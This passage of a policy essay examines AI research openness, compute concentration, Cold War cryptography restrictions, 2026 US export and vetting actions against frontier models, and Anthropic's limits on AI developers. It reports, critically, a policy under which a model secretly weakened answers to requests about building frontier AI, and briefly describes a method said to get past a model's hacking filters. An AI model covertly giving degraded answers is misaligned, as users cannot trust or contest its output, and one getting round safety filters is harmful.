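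On their account, the large companies also profit from what they give away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free toolkits for building AI models. Students learn these toolkits at university, so the companies can hire engineers who already know them, and improvements made by outsiders work with the companies' own systems. Open models bring similar benefits. After Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, hobbyists quickly worked out how to adapt it on cheap hardware, and according to a leaked Google memo, Meta had gained a planet's worth of free labour. Companies that rent out chips earn money whenever a customer runs an open model, whoever made it.

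Outsiders can gain from this exchange too. A hospital that adapts a free model gets a tool it couldn't have built, even if Meta learns from the adaptation. But the hospital then depends on Meta for the next version, and Meta, which doesn't need the hospital, can stop publishing.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism. If a developer publishes a model's weights but hides the data and owns the computing, it spreads a finished product but not "the capacity to produce or contest it". The point about producing models is convincing, but the one about contesting them is too strong, because anyone can test weights they have downloaded, and researchers constantly do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers from leading conferences and found that researchers used Meta's Llama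 models more than any others.

Download records also show that the leading companies can lose their lead in open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of them. By 2025 developers outside the top twenty had more than half, up from about a fifth, even with each altered copy credited to the developer of the original. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17 per cent of downloads and American ones 16 per cent. But these figures leave out closed models and count a download of a tiny model the same as one of a huge model.

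### What the DeepSeek case shows

Defenders of open research usually reply to this critique that published methods and weights make it cheaper to enter the industry. Tse and colleagues add that publication lets people in developing regions adapt frontier AI they could not have built. The standard example is DeepSeek, which drew on years of published research and became a serious rival to American companies within two years of its founding.

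DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. The final run took nearly 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that this sum excludes the earlier research and experiments. It works out to $2 per chip-hour, so it is best understood as the price of renting the chips for one successful run. A company starting from nothing would also have to pay for its failures, but publication can save it money because DeepSeek's papers help readers avoid some of them.

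DeepSeek also started with a wealthy parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. More detail comes from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek did not confirm the document. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) says that institutions that invested in the company vouched for it.

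In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he puts the company 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. He does not consider talent the bottleneck. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) summarizes him as saying that any difference in skill comes mostly from having fewer chips, because engineers who can run fewer experiments learn less.

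Staying near the frontier is becoming much more expensive. Liang estimated that one very large future model would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a later round of nearly $16 billion, whose investors included powerful state-backed institutions.

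Customers have benefited from the competition. The Straits Times reports that a standard task costs 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the two are not equally capable. Lindy AI, a San Francisco company, cut its bill by about 90% by switching from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Open research therefore helped a well-funded company challenge the leaders. This spread power from American companies to a Chinese one and its backers, which falls well short of spreading it to the public.

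### The sunk-cost test

Baumol's theory requires exit to be costless, so it fits badly where a newcomer has large sunk costs, which it cannot recover when it leaves. Sunk costs differ sharply between the business of selling answers from a finished model and that of training a new one.

Open weights make it fairly easy to enter the first business. A newcomer can download a model, rent chips, sell answers and stop renting if the price falls. Liang says this threat limits what he can charge. If he charged a hundred times his costs, a host whose costs were twenty times his could undercut him. He sets prices to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months, which he says leaves no profit for other companies that host DeepSeek's models.

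This is close to the behaviour Baumol predicted, but the price falls only to the level at which the next most efficient host would break even. DeepSeek can still make a large profit below that level. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own February 2025 analysis, which put the profit margin on its R1 service at 545 per cent.

Training costs are hard to recover. A developer can resell its chips, usually at a loss, but can't get back what it spent on electricity, rent and salaries. The trained model may soon be worth little, because better models replace it and competitors may give similar ones away. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that such costs favour firms that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. These firms use their computing to train better models, which attract customers,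 and spend the revenue on more computing.

Publication can reduce a sunk cost without removing it. Suppose a newcomer must spend $1 billion to train a model as good as the incumbent's. It would earn $1.5 billion above its running costs if the incumbent kept its prices, and $300 million if the incumbent cut them. If the newcomer thinks a price cut is 70 per cent likely, it expects to earn

0.3 × $1.5 billion + 0.7 × $0.3 billion = $0.66 billion

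and it stays out. If a published method halves the training cost to $500 million, entry becomes worthwhile on average, although the newcomer would still lose $200 million after a price cut.

Free knowledge can thus change whether a newcomer enters, but entry is still a large gamble. The calculation also depends on the incumbent's model staying the same. If the incumbent uses the published method to train a better one, the newcomer may have to spend another $1 billion to match it.

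### How quickly a newcomer falls behind

Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the computing used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months, or grown about fivefold a year. Scher's group and Aschenbrenner both use estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year.

Effective computing is a rough measure that multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the methods. Each year, a leader's computing grows fivefold and its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective computing grows fifteenfold. If everyone publishes, a newcomer with a fixed number of chips gains threefold and falls behind by a factor of five each year. If the leader's methods stay secret and the newcomer finds none of its own, the newcomer gains nothing and falls behind by a factor of 15. The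 last column of the table shows what happens if the methods reach the newcomer after six months.

| Years after starting level | Leader's advantage if methods are published | If methods stay secret | If methods leak after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 225 | 43 |
| 3 | 125 | 3,375 | 217 |

General methods seldom stay secret for years, so the newcomer is unlikely to face permanent secrecy, which looks disastrous for it. With a six-month delay, the newcomer's methods stay about 1.7 times (the square root of three) less efficient than the leader's, and nearly all the growth in the gap comes from chips. At these rates, a newcomer with slightly outdated methods would gain far more from a growing supply of computing than from faster publication.

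The example leaves out several things. Newcomers can raise money and buy chips, as DeepSeek has, and they can make discoveries or train on the outputs of the leader's model. The leader's fivefold growth will slow if the leader runs short of money or electricity. A gap in computing also overstates the gap in ability. In Kaplan's 2020 results, a fivefold increase in computing reduced a model's prediction error by only about 8 per cent, though small reductions in error can accompany large gains in ability.

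Liang's figures offer a rough check. If a leader's effective computing grows fifteenfold a year, it grows twentyfold in about 13 months. A company with equally good methods and a twentieth of the computing should therefore be about 13 months behind, within Liang's range of 12 to 18. Nobody has independently verified his figures, so the match is only suggestive.

Published methods still help a newcomer that is falling behind. Even if it never buys another chip, they triple its effective computing each year. If protecting a hospital takes 81 times the effective computing the newcomer has today, it will reach that level in four years with published methods. Without them, it would have to find better methods itself. By then, an attacker with more chips may have advanced enough to defeat that protection, but many uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, don't involve an opponent.

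### Four chips at a time

University scientists are much further from the frontier than DeepSeek. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, the chips used for most AI training. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs. On four H800s, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 80 years. The more efficient training method would reduce this to eight.

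Academics still write most of the research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers from universities and 1,425 from companies. But only 13 per cent of the papers were about pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and those used significantly more chips than the rest. Companies dominated the research that used the most computing power.

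It is hard to tell from published papers how much a shortage of chips limits research. Few authors state how many chips they used, and when Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, 46 per cent of those whose papers gave a figure had used more than they reported. Published papers also leave out the projects that scientists never tried because they lacked chips.

Institutions with more computing power tended to produce papers that were cited more often, although their reputation and contacts probably explain part of this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, concludes more cautiously that extra computing power does not guarantee influence. Scientists with few chips can do important work, but they cannot freely choose what to work on.

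Public computing helps somewhat. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Allen and Taufer warn that such resources may not reach poorer institutions. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. A research commons like Konwinski's would also have to stop anyone from closing the weights of a model that people had pooled their computing to train, a danger that *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes.

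Scientists who can't train a frontier model may still be able to study or use one. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about usage or results. The public terms of eight or nine programmes did not clearly establish that a scientist who won an award could start work without further permission from a university.

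Lavinda herself was awarded a workspace for 25 people. She asked her university whether her team could use it and had no substantive answer 18 days later. This one case proves little about other universities, and she found only three hidden conditions in the programmes when she had expected many. Still, her study suggests that counting awards overstates how many outsiders can examine a frontier model.

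### A map of the alternatives

In October 2026 Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey of efforts to build AI outside the dominant companies. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and describe nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They report four findings:

- AI development does not have to end in concentration.
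- The alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.
- Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working systems exist everywhere else.
- Most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The third finding is largely consistent with Widder, West and Whittaker's view of where power lies, although Vance-Law and Bligen are more hopeful about the rest of the industry. Their evidence shows more clearly that alternatives are possible than that they are changing the balance of power. The people building these alternatives wrote the three case studies, and a system can work well without attracting many users. A town might run its own small model to answer residents' questions and still have no influence over the companies that make the chips.

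An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argues that open research can help spread power but is not enough on its own. Governments would also have to fund public computing, enforce competition law and attach conditions such as open licences to their grants. Otherwise, public money could pay for research that mainly enriches the largest laboratories.

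### Holding a laboratory to account without matching it

Outsiders can show that a company's claim about its model is false without having a frontier model of their own. Suppose a company says that its model gives dangerous help in at most one of every 1,000 harmful requests. An auditor who sends 10,000 such requests should expect at most about ten failures. If there are 30, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a result that bad would occur less than once in a million tests if the claim were true. Even at $2.75 a request, the test would cost $27,500, less than 0.1% of the cost of a frontier training run.

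An auditor needs permission to send harmful requests and a promise that the company won't close the account or change the model during the audit. Examining a model's internals, or testing how easily someone could remove its safeguards, also requires the weights or secure access to them. Four GPUs are enough for this work on small models, but large models would need a shared public machine.

Claims about training are the hardest to check. If the laboratory says its cheap method makes models no less safe, outsiders could test this on small models, but the results might not hold for large ones. To check the claim for large models, they would need either a great deal of computing or the laboratory's records, including copies of the model saved during training. Using only a published chart, Besiroglu's group found errors in DeepMind's work, so good records can replace much of the computing. Because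 a laboratory could select records that support its claim, auditors should choose which records they see and be able to repeat a few experiments.

Outsiders increasingly lack such evidence even for models they can download. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

Researchers' independence matters as much as their access to computing. Marciniak wants them to have enough computing to test claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating, though he does not think they are entitled to unlimited amounts. Free cloud credits can steer universities towards work that suits the provider's products. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) advise universities to stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead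 judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

Universities would have to reward this work for it to happen. Allen and Taufer say that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, so a $27,500 audit may do little for a young scientist's career even if it exposes a serious danger. An auditor also can't replace the model that failed. A hospital that learns its system is unsafe needs another one, and somebody with enough computing power has to train it.

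## Who decides what is restricted, and who can challenge them

The people who restrict AI research or models usually also decide how much outsiders learn about the restriction. Suppose a government agency tells a laboratory not to publish a cheap training method. If the agency has published its criteria, the laboratory can argue that the method doesn't meet them. If the agency gives reasons, other scientists can check them for mistakes. The laboratory also needs somewhere to appeal, and the restriction needs to end on a set date unless the agency renews it, because otherwise the agency can keep it in place by doing nothing. Someone outside the agency also has to see the evidence. A restriction without any of these five safeguards may still be right, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it is.

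The same tests apply when a company refuses a customer. American scientists and officials argued over most of these tests in the 1970s, in relation to cryptography.

### The dispute over academic cryptography

Until the mid-1970s the NSA had little competition in American research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, researchers at MIT followed with a method that Clifford Cocks had already invented in secret at GCHQ.

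In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a conference on encryption research. He warned that scientists who published such research could break the law on arms exports, which treated information about encryption as a munition. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative, but the letter led MIT to stop mailing copies of its encryption paper while lawyers studied the law. At the conference Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two students' results himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

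The government also had power over inventions it had never paid for. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he wanted to patent. He could have gone to prison for discussing it. His university protested in public, and officials withdrew the order within about two months. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography. The scientists didn't learn of this advice until 1980.

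A group of academics and officials proposed a compromise in 1981. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the agency would tell them if it wanted changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five could read the paper and advise both. The NSA would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could ignore the advice and publish. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary.

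The NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers it saw. The system depended on everyone's cooperation, as Breit's had in 1940. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Research that is either classified or free

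By then the argument had spread to other sciences. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American laboratories. In August 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report after its chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel had received classified briefings. It concluded that the Soviet Union was obtaining a good deal of American technology, but that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. It recommended leaving almost all university research free and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. Between the two it allowed a narrow grey area for work that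 met all four of these conditions:

- The field is moving quickly from basic science to application.
- The work has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that protect the information equally well.

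For grey-area research, the government could read a manuscript at the same time as the journal and had 60 days to ask for changes, but it could not order them.

If today's rivals are substituted for the Soviet Union, the cheap training method probably meets the first three conditions. It would reach products within months, a hostile state could soon use it, and a way to train models is arguably a production technique. It fails the fourth because Chinese laboratories could discover it too. By the panel's reasoning, officials should therefore not restrict it, however useful it might be to an adversary.

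In September 1985 President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. An agency must decide before it awards the money whether the work needs to be classified. If it doesn't classify the work, it can't restrict how scientists carry it out or report it, except where a statute allows. Later administrations kept the directive.

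The rule is clear enough for a scientist to cite when challenging an official. Under it, an agency can't ask for a quiet delay or hold a paper because it seems "sensitive". The agency can still decline to fund the research, which is how the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens works. Classification decisions are much harder to challenge, since the agency makes them itself and outsiders can't see the evidence.

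NSDD-189 also protects a much smaller share of AI research than it did of physics research. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, and companies now build nearly all the leading models. If a university group with a federal grant discovers the cheap training method, officials must classify it or let the group publish. A company that discovers it can keep it secret without asking anyone, and the directive gives outsiders no way to object.

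### Export rules for publication and foreign colleagues

The main statutes that NSDD-189 leaves in place are export laws. The Commerce Department's export rules don't control published information, or technology from fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or to refugees with protected status.

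Suppose an American professor and a student from India develop the cheap training method at a university. While they are free to publish it, they can discuss it with each other and anyone else. If a sponsor then gains the right to block the paper for security reasons, the work is no longer excluded from export controls. If the government's control list restricts that kind of technology for India, the professor needs a licence before explaining the next step to the student. General methods for training AI have mostly not been on such lists, but a laboratory could lose the exclusion by promising to hold back dangerous work.

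In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government because it had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. Two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, objecting that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered no prompt review by a court. These objections match three of the tests above. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final decision on whether officials could require a licence for publication itself.

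### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the US government began to vet finished models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the NSA decide, using classified tests, whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners would get early access.

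The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public gets it.

The order explicitly rules out reading this section as authority for a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so it gives no appeal to a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model. Elsewhere, the order directed officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This could help defenders whom Project Glasswing left out.

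The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several gaps. A major developer could refuse to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Collecting details of the most capable models in federal computer systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

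Keeping the tests classified is defensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. Publishing who may apply, how long a review takes and how to object to the result creates neither danger.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski described.

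Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic understood the evidence to be a way around Fable 5's filters, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which this method exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that withdrawing models on such grounds would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

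This account comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government has not published its own. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted soon afterwards that officials had not published the order, their reasons for it, or its legal basis. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

#### The legal basis

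The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had often sent such letters to firms that sold chips or chip-making equipment to China. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department cited two powers in this letter. One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

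The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or a customer's use of it over the internet as an export. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or the technology behind it, and those three opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

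Not all lawyers thought the letter was unlawful. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear (Rozenshtein, 2026).

#### How the restriction ended

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's hacking filters, therefore came back first, and the exemption did not help Fable 5's ordinary customers. This order makes sense if officials were worried about unknown users, because they knew who the partners were but could not know who might find a way around Fable 5's filters.

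The department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Martijn Rasser counts 18 days without the models in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). He blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to evaluate such risks, which left officials with blunt emergency powers.

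One customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models they worked with. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Export law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency, so Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case once the directive ended.

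So no judge decided whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. The government had also backed down before a final ruling in Bernstein's case and in the one against *The Progressive*. Each time, officials dropped or relaxed the restriction but kept the legal theory behind it, which they could use again.

### Whether the directive was a punishment

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its products in their government work.

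*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people in the industry therefore saw the June letter as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought the letter on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was, which he said supplied the "legal predicate".

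Courts have issued conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's measures. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic then asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would let the government punish firms for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

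Neither ruling was about the Commerce Department's letter. The Californian finding makes it reasonable to be suspicious of the letter, but no public evidence shows that the officials who sent it meant to punish Anthropic. They lifted the directive within three weeks, and in the same month the government asked OpenAI to limit a new model too. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis writes that the directive may reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or may have been misguided or disproportionate. The department might have settled the question by publishing its reasons.

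CEPA, a think tank in Washington, raises a stronger objection to the procedure. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and the American government then forced it offline within a day of a complaint from another company. New evidence can justify a new decision, even so soon. But when a complaint comes from a possible competitor, someone independent should test it before officials act, or very soon afterwards if they can't wait.

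### A framework that outsiders can't read

The officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, or by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the public still didn't know on that date, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. News coverage through early December doesn't mention the text being published.

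Outsiders know about the scope of the White House vetting policy mostly from leaks. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico in August that it would exempt open-weight models and concentrate on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford, and open models were less capable than the best closed ones at the time.

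It looks odd as a security measure, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a test reveals a problem but can't recall published weights. A threshold based only on hacking skill would exempt weak models, whether open or closed, and cover an open model once it became dangerous. The unpublished text may already contain such a condition.

#### The charge of licensing in disguise

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and Conner, its vice president for technology policy, also wrote this article. His main evidence is how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called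 this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

OpenAI asked permission and waited for the answer, as if it needed a licence, though nobody has shown that officials threatened it. The company described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and it may have preferred an orderly delay to a fight. Whatever its reason, the effect on its customers was the same, and they had nobody to appeal to.

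Conner also describes abuses the secrecy would allow. A president could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in go ahead. Conner presents these as hypothetical, and no evidence has emerged that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily.

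The September accord between the White House and six companies is slightly more open, because the government has published dates for it. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose their own auditors. The accord may reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but it gives customers and scientists no way to contest a restriction.

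### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI developers

In the week Anthropic lost access to its own models, it had to defend a restriction it had placed on other people, the policy Konwinski criticised, under which Fable 5 could secretly give some users worse answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which applied the hidden limits to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software for a large training run or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model's internal workings to make the answer less useful. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic dealt openly with attempts to copy the model, although some accounts describe the hidden limits as a measure against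 them.

Anthropic disclosed the policy deep in a 319-page document about the model's safety, but did not tell individual users when the limits affected them. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to write code for testing the cheap training method on a larger model. If Anthropic secretly weakens the code, the test fails and the group may report that the method doesn't work. An open refusal would delay them by an afternoon, because they could use another model or write the code themselves.

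Researchers noticed the passage within a day and protested. On 10 June Anthropic announced it would make the limits visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who use the API receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change.

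The company kept the restriction itself, and it has offered three reasons for it. They don't justify refusing the same people:

| Reason | Whom it gives grounds to refuse | Whom it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may not use the model to build competing ones | Commercial rivals | A university that won't sell its model |
| Foreign adversaries could catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them | Developers in hostile countries | American and allied developers |
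| Other developers may build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards | Careless developers | Developers at least as careful as Anthropic |

The filters react to the subject of a request, whoever sends it, so even a careful American university that asks about training infrastructure gets the weaker model. Vetting users, as trusted access does for security firms, would fit the reasons for the restrictions better. Anthropic has not announced a way for researchers to apply for access or appeal.

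### Safety arguments that protect a market

*Anthropic Reverses Course on Hidden AI Restrictions Following Developer Backlash*, citing Wired, reports that critics accused Anthropic of anti-competitive behaviour as well as secrecy. Critics also accuse the leading firms more broadly of exaggerating danger to keep competitors out. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and LeCun has said much the same of Amodei.

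Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, pointed to a conflict of interest. If the aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, he wrote, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier does not advance. Anthropic instead uses its best models in its own research while limiting what others can do with them. But Howard's plan would help competitors catch up, and Bostrom's argument about close races suggests that they might then take fewer safety precautions.

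*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, defends the restriction and condemns only the secrecy. It argues that a company may refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motives are partly competitive. That defence is fair while customers can get a comparable model elsewhere. It would be much weaker if one company were far ahead, because that company would then decide who could do a whole kind of research.

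Some events of 2026 count against the charge of capture. Anthropic has called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, including its own, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its warnings contributed to an order that took its best products off the market. According to Politico, the August framework covers leading firms and exempts their cheaper rivals, so if those firms did shape it, they did so to their own disadvantage.

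A rule can favour the companies that ask for it even if nobody lies about the danger. Anthropic reports that it, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's filters. A law that required this much testing from every developer would be a small burden on a company worth $965 billion, but it could stop a small developer from releasing anything. The critics have pointed to Anthropic's interests and public statements but have not produced evidence that it invented a danger. A regulator would do better to check the danger and work out whom the rule would burden than to guess whether the company is sincere.

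### The same five tests for companies and officials

The table applies the tests from the start of this section to public and private restrictions, including the internal review that DeepMind tightened in 2025. "None known" means that no such procedure is public.

| Restriction | Published criteria | Reasons given | Appeal | Time limit | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of manuscripts, 1981 plan | Only in general terms | To the author, where secrecy allowed | An advisory committee | Not needed, as the author could publish | Yes, with three of five members from outside the NSA |
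| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Orally, to the company | A licence application or a lawsuit | None announced | None before it ended |
| White House framework, August 2026 | No | To developers, as officials see fit | None known | 30 days, but only for the government's own early access | None known |
| DeepMind's review of papers | No | None in public | None known | Six months for some papers | None known |
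| Anthropic's limits at launch | In the system card | None to the user affected | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's limits after 10 June | In the system card | Yes, through the API | None announced | None | None |

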